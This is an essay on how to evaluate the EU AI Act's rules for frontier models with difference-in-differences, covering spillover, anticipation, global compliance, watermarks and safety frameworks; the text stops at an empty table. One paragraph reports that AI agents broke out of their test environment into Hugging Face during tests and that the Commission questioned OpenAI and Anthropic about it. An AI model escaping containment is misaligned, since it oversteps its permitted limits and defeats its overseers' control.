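# Evaluating frontier AI regulation when no jurisdiction is left untreated

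## Background: comparison groups and the EU rules for frontier models

Policy evaluation is the part of social science that measures what a law or programme changed. Its standard method is comparison: an evaluator takes a place that adopted a law, finds a similar place that did not, and looks at whether the two moved apart afterwards. In recent years governments have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, which only a small number of developers make. The European Union did so with its AI Act, and it is reasonable to ask what the Act has achieved. The standard method has trouble answering. The same models ship worldwide, their developers may follow EU rules in markets where those rules do not apply, and other governments have written rules of their own. There may be no untreated comparison jurisdiction left, meaning a country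 or region whose outcomes the law does not affect and which can therefore show what would have happened without it. (Evaluators took the word "treated" from medicine. A treated place is one that has the law.)

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose a country passes a road-safety law in January, and by the end of the year its road deaths have fallen by a fifth. The law may have caused the fall, but a mild winter, higher fuel prices or newer cars may have too. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to know how many people would have died on the same roads that year without the law. This number, the counterfactual, cannot be observed because a country cannot both pass a law and not pass it, so the evaluator has to use something observable in its place.

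To estimate what would have happened without a law, evaluators most often use a comparison group, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Northland and Southland each have their own makers of medical software, who sell only at home. Northland passes a law that pushes makers to have an outside laboratory test each product before release. The evaluator records the share of new products tested this way.

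| | Year before the law | Year after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (law) | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Southland (no law) | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts Southland's change from Northland's, which gives an estimated effect of 30 − 15 = 15 points. The evaluator assumes that without the law Northland would have gone from 40% to 55%, and attributes the rest of the rise to 70% to the law. An evaluator who looked only at Northland would credit the law with all 30 points, even though testing also rose in Southland, which had no law, perhaps because hospitals had started to ask for testing. An evaluator who compared the two countries only in the later year would credit the law with 25 points, even though Northland was already 10 points ahead before the law existed.

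Mealli and Viviens (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, write the calculation like this, with Y₀ for the outcome before, Y₁ for the outcome after and E for the average over a group:

DiD = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | treated group] − E[Y₁ − Y₀ | comparison group]

What the evaluator wants is something else, the average treatment effect on the treated:

E[Y₁ with the law − Y₁ without the law | treated group]

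The term "Y₁ without the law" is the counterfactual, Northland's 55%. The formula for the estimate contains only quantities the evaluator can observe, so this term does not appear in it. The two expressions are equal if certain assumptions hold, and three of those assumptions matter most.

Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. They need not start at the same level, and Northland and Southland did not. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because one of the two trends is the counterfactual. Evaluators usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have done so in the year being studied. If Northland's hospitals were pushing harder than Southland's, so that its share would have risen by 25 points anyway, the law's real effect was 5 points and the estimate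 of 15 is three times the real effect.

No anticipation means that the coming law had not already changed behaviour in the "before" year. Suppose Northland's makers read the bill and began testing early, and that without the bill their share that year would have been 32%. The baseline then already includes 8 points of the law's effect, so the table shows 15 points when the real effect is 23.

No interference means that the law in one group does not affect outcomes in the other. The invented example meets this condition because the makers sell only at home. If a Northland firm sold the same product in Southland and tested it once for both markets, Southland's figure would rise because of Northland's law. Subtracting Southland's change would then remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Mealli and Viviens observe that critics of the method have mostly argued about parallel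 trends, while several of the most influential recent papers on difference-in-differences never mention interference, even though their notation rules it out.

The classic application concerns the minimum wage, which New Jersey raised in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the rise. They reported in 1994 that employment in the New Jersey restaurants had not fallen relative to the Pennsylvania ones, although the simplest textbook model predicts a fall. Much of the study's appeal came from comparing New Jersey with a state that shared a border, a regional economy and restaurant chains with it. But those ties are also a reason to worry about interference, which is why Mealli and Viviens return to the case. Workers could drive across the Delaware for a better-paid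 job, so New Jersey's rise could also have affected restaurants in Pennsylvania.

### The EU rules for general-purpose models

Much of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by how people use them and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as education, biometrics and migration. Frontier models come under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The law firm briefing *The EU AI Act*, by Slaughter and May, describes this chapter as a late addition, made in response to criticism that the draft failed to cater for GPT-type models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems. The duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based,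 so they cover American developers that sell in Europe.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists duties to cooperate with the authorities and, for providers outside the EU, to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models are classed as having systemic risk.

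Frontier models fall into the Act's systemic-risk class. Article 51 presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate other models on other grounds. Slaughter and May note that the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. They give the example of a small model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can pick up many of the larger model's abilities and still stay under the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the computation that went into the larger model. This matters to an evaluator because the threshold marks the edge of the treated group.

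Article 55 adds duties for models above the threshold. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant harms as humans losing control of a model, its use for cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

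A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025, spells out these broad phrases. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Slaughter and May find that the Code appears to go further than the Act in many areas, yet the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories get "increased trust" from the Commission, but it remains unclear how much that will help them when something goes wrong. So a developer that now commissions outside tests may be doing so because the Act requires it, because it signed the Code,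 or because it was going to anyway. Distinguishing these reasons would require a counterfactual for what the developer would have done without the Act or the Code.

### When the law began, and what enforcement there has been

Difference-in-differences compares outcomes before and after a policy takes effect, but the AI Act has no single obvious start date. *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 but could not be enforced for the first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase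 Begins* (2026), those fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) puts enforcement at August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, so a single developer can have one model that is subject to enforcement and an older one that is not.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* concluded that it will be years before anyone can assess the law's full impact. That is fair for the Act as a whole, but the chapter on general-purpose models kept its dates, so an evaluator of frontier regulation need not wait for the rest.

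Anticipation is the more serious problem. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, recalls that supervision before August 2026 was very cooperative and that providers were free to use the time to prepare. If they did, a comparison that treats 2 August 2026 as the start of the law includes a year or more of its effect in the baseline. Moving the start back to August 2025 helps, but by then the text of the Act had been public for a year and the Code had been out since July. An even earlier baseline, say from 2022, would be free of the Act's effects but would also exclude nearly every model the Act now governs.

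Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, to 24 August 2026; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with it.

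The Commission's next questions were about incidents that summer. During tests in July, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported similar events. On 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The mention of "development"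 in Article 55 seems to support her, though no court has ruled on the point.

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in an interview that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, corrective order or formal proceeding under the rules for general-purpose models. An open letter to the European Council, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged EU leaders to ensure that the rules are fully enforced and complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. An evaluation of the law at this point measures the effect of the duties combined with the prospect of enforcement, and relies largely on information that the regulated companies supply.

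### Why the United States looks like Pennsylvania

The United States is the obvious comparison group for the EU. It is a rich market of similar size where people use the same models, and it has no federal statute with comparable duties, although some states have legislated. An evaluator could record an outcome in both places before and after August 2025 and compare the changes. But the outcome people care about most, a catastrophe of the kind on the Commission's list, happens too rarely for this to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100 without the Act and 1 in 200 with it. Halving such a risk would make the Act very valuable, yet the chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years is about 90 percent without it (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 95 percent with it. The evaluator would therefore most likely count zero catastrophes in both places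 whether or not the Act reduced the risk. If an engineered pandemic did occur, it would spread to both places.

Smaller incidents are more numerous, but counts of them can mislead. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents. If they comply, the recorded European count may rise while the actual number of incidents falls, and comparing it with counts elsewhere would then make the law look harmful.

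## Deciding which effect of the regulation to measure

The AI Act could affect more than incidents and catastrophes. Someone who asks whether it worked may want to know whether developers now test their models more thoroughly, whether a chatbot behaves differently in Lisbon than in Boston, whether Europeans have had to do without some models, or whether fewer people have come to harm. These questions can have different answers. If the Act made a developer test twice as thoroughly, and the developer then sold the same product everywhere, an evaluator who compared the product in Lisbon and Boston would find no difference and might conclude that the Act did nothing.

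An evaluator has to choose which effect to measure before choosing a comparison group, because the effect determines what to observe (developers, products or people). It also determines whether a place without the law could serve as a comparison even in principle. For some effects no place could, however many countries declined to regulate AI.

### Four effects and how to observe them

The practice effect is the effect of a regulation on how developers test, secure, document and report on their models, wherever people use the models. To measure it, an evaluator observes developers or the individual models they release. The Code of Practice is a good source of outcomes. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to give testers enough time, for example 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluator could record how many days testers had with each model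 before release, and whether any of them came from outside the company. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that reports to the AI Office state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they drew out its abilities and which hazards they covered. Christoph intends this as a template that regulators in several countries could read, but an evaluator could also use it to score developers' test reports from before and after the Act.

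The product effect is a regulation's effect on the difference between the version offered in the regulated territory and the version offered elsewhere. Each observation is of one version in one territory. An evaluator could send the same thousand prompts from an account in Madrid and an account in Toronto and count how many each version refuses. An untreated place can exist in principle, because a developer can change one version and leave the other alone. But if the developer responds to the Act by adding the same warning to both versions, the product effect is zero by definition, even though the Act has changed the product for everybody.

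The availability effect is how a model's absence or late arrival in a territory affects people there. The evaluator observes those people or the firms they work for, and might record how long programmers take to finish a standard task. Because the treatment is going without the model, any country where the model is on sale counts as untreated, even one with a strict AI law of its own. Shahn and Hatfield (2025), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, point out that the label "treated" is partly a matter of convention. In a study of a law's repeal, for example, researchers might call the places without the law treated.

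An evaluator who finds that a model is missing or late in Europe still has to show that the regulation caused this. The delay or absence may be an intended result of the regulation, since signatories of the Code promise to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model when they judge its risks unacceptable. But a company may also launch late in Europe because it is short of computing capacity.

Finally, an evaluator could measure the effect on harm, which is the change in the damage people suffer because of these models. Some harm is local, such as fraud in which a caller imitates a relative's voice to get money from a resident. An evaluator might compare the sum lost to such fraud per 100,000 residents with that in a similar country without the law. But this works only if the offender and the victim are both inside the territory. A fraudster in a third country who uses a version of a model with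 no European safeguards can still phone a pensioner in Lyon, and the loss would appear in the French figures.

Other harms, including most of those on the Commission's list, cross borders by nature. Manipulation may be partly local because it could target a single electorate, but nothing confines a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic to one country. If the Act led a developer to make its model less useful to hackers, hospitals in Ohio would benefit along with hospitals in Poland. An evaluator who compared attacks on the two groups would miss this benefit because both received it.

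### Why a developer's safety work has no European copy

An evaluator who wants to measure the practice effect might use the usual design, with the EU as the treated group and the United States as the comparison.

Training a frontier model produces one large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model responds. The developer then runs copies of them on servers around the world. People in Lisbon and Boston use the same parameters, so if testers find that the model can help someone make a chemical weapon, the finding applies in both cities.

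The Act's main duties concern this shared model. Under the Code, signatories carry out a full risk assessment and write a report on it for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. A developer that launches everywhere on the same day therefore finishes this work before either city has the model. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use.

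Security is even harder to divide by territory. Signatories undertake to keep a registry of all the devices and locations that store a model's unreleased parameters. Covering every location makes practical sense because a thief who copies the parameters from a server in Oregon gets the same model as one who copies them from Frankfurt, and can run it anywhere. A developer that guarded only its European servers would therefore protect no one, including Europeans.

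Testing and security have one value per model, so an evaluator comparing the EU with the United States must enter the same number for both. Suppose, using invented figures, that outside testers had 5 days with a developer's models before the Act and 20 days after it, and that the Act caused the whole increase. The change is 15 days in both places, so difference-in-differences gives 15 − 15 = 0. It would also give 0 if the Act had caused none of the increase.

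Shahn and Hatfield show that when two groups both go from untreated to treated, and would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference-in-differences formula gives the difference between the effects on the two groups but not either effect by itself. If a developer does the work once per model, the effect is the same in both groups, so the difference is zero however large the effect is.

People outside the EU use the same model parameters as Europeans, so a company cannot test a model for Europeans only. This is a separate problem from global compliance, in which a company chooses to follow EU rules elsewhere. Companies can reverse that choice, and how often they make it is an empirical question. Replacing the United States with a country that has no AI law and no plans for one does not help, because people there also use the same parameters. The untreated unit would have to be a developer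 that does not sell in the EU, or a model that the Act does not cover. An evaluator can compare those with regulated developers and models, but can no longer rely on comparing places.

### Filters, labels and other things that can differ by country

Companies vary their products by country, and some of the variation looks like safety work. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the draft Act, use "forking" for the point at which a company splits one product into two. If a rule requires different training data, the company must fork early and pay to train a second model. If changing the interface is enough, it can fork late and cheaply. Their example is Tesla, which complied with revised European rules by using a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driving software there, while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.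 Siegmann and Anderljung expect that companies will usually be able to recognise EU users cheaply, for instance by internet address.

The Code's examples of safety measures differ in how easily a developer could limit them to Europe. A developer that wanted to filter training data for Europe alone would have to train a second model. Filters on what users type and what the model replies, and rules about which accounts get access, are much easier to set by country. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that can teach a model to refuse certain requests, falls in between, because a developer could fine-tune one version for Europe and another for everyone else. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), both versions would still count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines, so an evaluator cannot assume that everyone using a model is using the same version. Signatories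 must describe the different versions, and any differences in their safeguards, in their reports to the AI Office, so those reports are a good place to start for an evaluator who has access to them.

These differences are product effects, and an evaluator can find them by testing each version. They do not undermine the argument about safety work, because the developer can decide what a filter must catch, and find out whether users can get around it, once for all countries.

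Monitoring after release is a better counterexample to the claim that practice has no geographic contrast. Siegmann and Anderljung note that human oversight and monitoring probably need more staff when a company extends them to more customers, as content moderation does on social media. A developer might therefore pay people to review European accounts and nobody to review the rest. Practice would then differ by territory, and a geographic comparison could detect the difference. The claim is safe for training, security and testing before release, but weaker for what developers do afterwards.

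Documentation can differ too. Christoph describes a compliance team that has to decide whether to prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also accept. If the team prepares one for Europe alone, there will be a European report but no American one. An evaluator who counted reports would then find a large effect, but only because the company had filed papers with the regulator that required them.

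Another exception is a model that its developer never offers in the EU. The Act's duties would not apply to it, so the developer could legally test it less than its other models. It would be an untreated model, though probably an imperfect one, because the same staff would work on it with the same tests and security systems, and they may have finished most of the work before the company decided to keep the model out of Europe.

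The table matches each effect to a possible comparison.

| Effect | What the evaluator observes | Outcome to collect | Could an untreated place exist in principle? | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | A developer or a model | Days of outside testing before release | No, for work done once per model; yes, for monitoring done country by country | Developers or models that the rules affect more and less |
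| Product | One version in one territory | Share of test prompts refused | Yes, if the developer leaves the other version alone | The EU version and a version elsewhere, before and after |
| Availability | People or firms in a territory | Time programmers take over a task | Yes, where the model is on sale | People with and without the model in the same period |
| Local harm | Residents of a territory | Money lost to voice-imitation fraud | Yes, if the safeguards, offenders and victims all stay inside their own territory | Similar territories with and without the safeguard |
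| Cross-border harm | The world | Number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals | No | Before and after, or tests of how much a model helps an attacker |

### A worked choice: model security and deepfake labels

A parliament might ask one evaluator whether the Act has made frontier models harder to steal, and another whether it has led to more labels on deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video generated or altered with AI.

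The security question is about what developers do, so the first evaluator should not look for a comparison country. They could record when each developer adopted each measure in the Code's security appendix, such as the registry of stored parameters or the encryption of parameters in transit. They will have few developers to observe. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

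The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model anyone can download. But if a company keeps all its models in the same data centres, it will protect the exempt ones too, and this interference between models would push an estimate based on comparing them towards zero. Comparing developers that have more at stake in the EU with those that have less is more promising, provided that they let the evaluator see security records they have good reason to keep private.

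The second evaluator can use geography, but first has to decide which duty to study. The Act's transparency rules cover AI systems in general, not just frontier models, and two of them matter here. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that generated content must carry a detectable mark and that deployers, the organisations that use AI tools, must disclose deepfakes. The Commission's June 2026 voluntary code on labelling also separates the two, with provenance rules for providers of the tools and visible labels for deployers (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026). A provider may well build one marking system into its tool for all countries, but an advertiser labels a particular video for a particular audience, so visible labels can easily differ between countries.

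The evaluator could therefore collect deepfake advertisements by the same companies in the EU and in a country with no labelling rule, and record the share with a visible label before and after 2 August 2026, when the duty began to apply. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 65% in the EU and from 20% to 35% in the other country. Subtracting the other country's rise from the EU's gives an estimated effect of 45 − 15 = 30 points. But if the companies added labels in the other country only because they had started to do so for Europe, the Act's effect in the EU was the full 45 points. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of spread plausible if customers came to see disclosure as a sign that a company is trustworthy. They looked for evidence from California's 2018 law on disclosing bots, but found no published evaluation of its effects elsewhere.

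If the parliament instead wanted to know about the providers' marks, the timetable would help. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August, and the law firm Sidley notes that the delay affects only the marking duty. For four months, new tools had to mark their output and older tools did not, so the evaluator can compare the two groups within the EU. The comparison is imperfect because companies could have rushed tools out in July to gain the extra months.

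## Checking whether any jurisdiction is still untreated

In the invented example of medical software, Southland could serve as a comparison for Northland because it had no testing law and its makers sold only at home. With frontier models, both conditions can fail, because a country may pass its own rules and a developer may follow EU rules there even if the country never adopted them. An evaluator has to check both conditions for each duty, because a country can be treated for one duty and untreated for another.

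### When a company follows EU rules everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules the Brussels Effect. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules in markets where those rules do not apply (global compliance). In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto form. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. The market must also be inelastic, meaning companies cannot easily take their business elsewhere, and the product must be non-divisible, meaning a separate version for the EU would cost more than applying EU rules everywhere (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

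Siegmann and Anderljung reworked these conditions for AI in August 2022, when the Act was still a draft and ChatGPT had not been released. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, which depends on how large the market is and how much the regulation shrinks it. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. That second decision depends partly on customers outside the EU, who can switch to a rival that ignores EU rules. A hospital in Denver has that option, while a hospital in Lyon can only buy compliant AI or go without.

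Their account of the second decision comes down to a comparison of costs. A company that already complies in the EU will comply everywhere if

V + L < D + I

where V is the cost of extending compliance to users outside the EU, L is the business the company loses there because customers dislike the change, D is the cost of keeping a second version, and I is the cost of telling European users from others.

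Suppose, with invented numbers, that extending an EU labelling rule to the rest of the world would cost a company €1 million a year and drive away €6 million of business. A second, unlabelled version would cost €10 million, and sorting users by country €1 million. Labelling everywhere costs €7 million and splitting costs €11 million, so the company labels everywhere. A year later its engineers find a cheap way to switch the label on and off by country, and the cost of the second version, D, falls to €2 million. Splitting now costs €3 million, so the company drops the label outside the EU. The comparison place has gone from treated to untreated without any change in the law.

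Each term can vary. L can be negative if customers see EU compliance as a sign of quality or would punish a double standard. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies are exposed to similar criticism from the press and their own staff. The term I rises with the penalty for mistaking a European for an outsider. D is low for a company that already keeps separate regional versions. The number of competitors matters too, because a few large companies can all adopt a rule together without losing customers to each other. For example, Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

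From this, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would probably apply new risk-management systems worldwide, because most of the cost is in setting them up. They thought a Brussels Effect was plausible for general-purpose models if the final Act put duties on them, which it did. They expected companies to sell different versions in different markets where those markets were already regional, where a late change to the product was enough to comply, where each extra customer added much to the cost, or where buyers abroad did not value compliance. A rule that required training on European data would also force companies to make separate versions, and a company that already maintains two versions has less reason to make them alike.

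### Two companies, one watermark rule

The best evidence so far concerns a duty outside the frontier chapter. The Act's transparency rules require providers to mark AI-generated text so that a machine can recognise it. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words that fit equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast". A watermarking system instead chooses using a secret key and the few preceding words, so whoever holds the key can later estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the passage.

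Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) attributes the watermark to the AI Act and says the company applies it worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marks cover the chatbot, the coding tool and the interface through which other companies use the model, though some platforms may not support them. Slaughter and May call the worldwide use of the watermark perhaps the most significant sign of a Brussels Effect among providers, but add that it may have more to do with computing capacity, since serving different versions of a model to different regions takes a great deal of it. The difficulty of varying the model by region means that D in the inequality was high.

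Two months later, on 5 October 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and announced a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU only. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* reports that American and British users will see no change. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*), but it is off by default outside the EU (Engadget, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

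On this duty, then, Toronto is treated for Claude and untreated for ChatGPT. An evaluator who pooled the two chatbots would average a valid comparison with an invalid one. Toronto's status for Claude could also change, because Anthropic is still looking at other approaches and could one day confine the mark to Europe, like the company in the invented example.

Even Anthropic's stated reason needs checking. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, points out that a very similar Californian act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, 2 August 2026, and may also have played a part. The Californian act covers images, video and audio but not text. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude now attaches signed metadata to media files. The Californian act could help to explain that metadata, but it is unlikely to explain the text watermark,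 for which the EU duty is the likelier cause.

An evaluator can test these announcements, with some difficulty. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Engadget reports a success rate of around 80 percent on shorter texts. If a detector finds 80 percent of marked passages, never raises a false alarm, and flags 40 percent of the passages in a sample, then 50 percent of them are marked (0.40 divided by 0.80). Press reports also differ on where OpenAI draws the boundary. TechRadar refers to customers who live in the EU, while Engadget refers to text generated there. A French student on exchange in Montreal would be inside the boundary under the first description and outside it under the second.

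Some safety measures also apply only in certain jurisdictions. In January 2026, after users had prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, the social network X announced that it would block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. A geographic comparison could in principle detect the effect of that block. But the block follows laws on intimate images in many countries, so it does not separate the EU from everyone else, and an evaluator would need to check whether it applied in the chosen control jurisdiction. In the same week, X also stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied that restriction to all users.

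The Act can also apply directly to foreign products. According to Slaughter and May, it covers AI systems outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used" inside it. For example, someone might generate a picture in India and post it on a social network that Germans read. The Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use, but don't make clear what a provider must do to qualify. A cautious provider with no European customers might therefore mark its output in its home market. Slaughter and May expect other providers to withhold features from Europe.

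### Safety frameworks and the Code's signatories

The evidence is weaker for the frontier chapter. Its duties under the Code of Practice include writing a safety framework, which states the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Christoph expects companies to write one package for several regulators if a common format makes that cheapest, but he gives no record of what they have done.

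*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frontier AI frameworks, including the EU's Code, American state bills and an industry proposal. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. One document could cover most of these provisions. CSIS also reports that researchers at Oxford's Martin School compared companies' published frameworks with the Code in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment.

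Alignment does not show which came first. Leading AI companies had already promised to write such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the Code. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model and describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all the texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported a California bill and then led the drafting of the Code's section on technical risk mitigation. The study also finds that the United States influenced the EU, whose negotiators used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a benchmark for their own compute threshold.

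An evaluator could get further by looking for content that only the EU asks for. According to CSIS, the American state laws and bills all cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and most cover loss of control, but none covers large-scale manipulation. The Code does cover it, so if a developer's worldwide framework gained a section on manipulation after July 2025, the Code is a plausible reason. Google DeepMind added one in September 2025, although it presented the change as a result of its own research on manipulation. In April 2025, when the Code was already in draft, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but the method takes little work, and all the documents are public.

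The list of signatories is a poor guide to who is untreated, because developers that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the Act. Most of the large American developers signed the whole Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but a model that Meta sells in the EU still comes under Articles 53 and 55. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can at most show what the Code adds to the Act.

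*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, by Hajdari for Euronews, covers a far larger sample. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47 percent of those citing the AI Act in their published policies had headquarters outside the EU, which it calls evidence of a Brussels Effect. But these companies make up roughly 3 percent of the sample. Only 13 percent of the companies (about 386) had any AI governance framework, 53 percent of those (about 205) cited the Act, and 47 percent of those (about 96) had headquarters outside the EU.

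Hajdari adds that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the location of their headquarters doesn't establish that. The Act can cover an American software firm with customers in Milan, and such a firm may well be among the 96. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company changed its products, and the data include no earlier period for comparison. The biggest problem is that the sample covers every sector, including banks and healthcare companies, while very few companies develop frontier models. The figures are some evidence of the Act's reputation among large companies, but very little evidence of whether an American developer tests its models differently because of it.

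### The GDPR precedent and the sceptics

Spillover has been measured better for an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how organisations use the personal data of people in the EU. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before that date and six months after it. They recorded how often each site sent its visitors' browsers to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, which can use these connections to track people. Websites cut these connections substantially once the GDPR applied, and so did websites that the law did not bind. An evaluator who used the second group as an untreated comparison would have underestimated the law's effect. Because both groups changed, the evidence that the GDPR was the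 cause rests largely on timing, and a change in the advertising industry that same spring could look similar. The comparison with AI is also loose. A website owner can remove a tracker by deleting a few lines of code, and those not bound by the law did so partly out of caution or convenience. A developer does some of the work on a frontier model only once, so regulation that changes that work spills over completely, whatever the developer prefers.

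Sceptics doubt that other countries will copy the AI Act as they did the GDPR. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis found that, apart from Peru, whose laws lack oversight, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. (The Canadian bill had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, before she wrote.) She blames the Act's complexity, its high costs before launch and the fact that it came ahead of international negotiations. Crum argues that AI differs from data protection because its risks are far less certain and companies may want regulation to make customers trust them. He expects governments to watch each other's results and copy selectively, with the EU learning from others as much as they learn from it.

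Even if Bologa is right that no major power will copy the Act, she allows that a few technology giants might build once to EU specifications, so their customers elsewhere would get products that follow those rules. Canada, for example, may still get Claude's watermark. Crum's version is a bigger problem for the evaluator than it first appears, because if regulators keep borrowing from each other, the EU's own rules partly reflect what California or Seoul did, and each group in the comparison has influenced the other.

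### Places that now have their own rules

A jurisdiction stops being a good control if it changes its own AI rules during the years under study, even if it does not copy the EU. A law that was in force before the study began and did not change is less of a problem, because difference-in-differences compares changes, but few AI laws are that old.

The table lists the obvious candidates for an untreated jurisdiction. The last column omits the practice effect because no jurisdiction can serve as a control for work that a developer does once per model.

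| Place | What binds developers | From when | Same developers as in the EU? | Effects it could still serve for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
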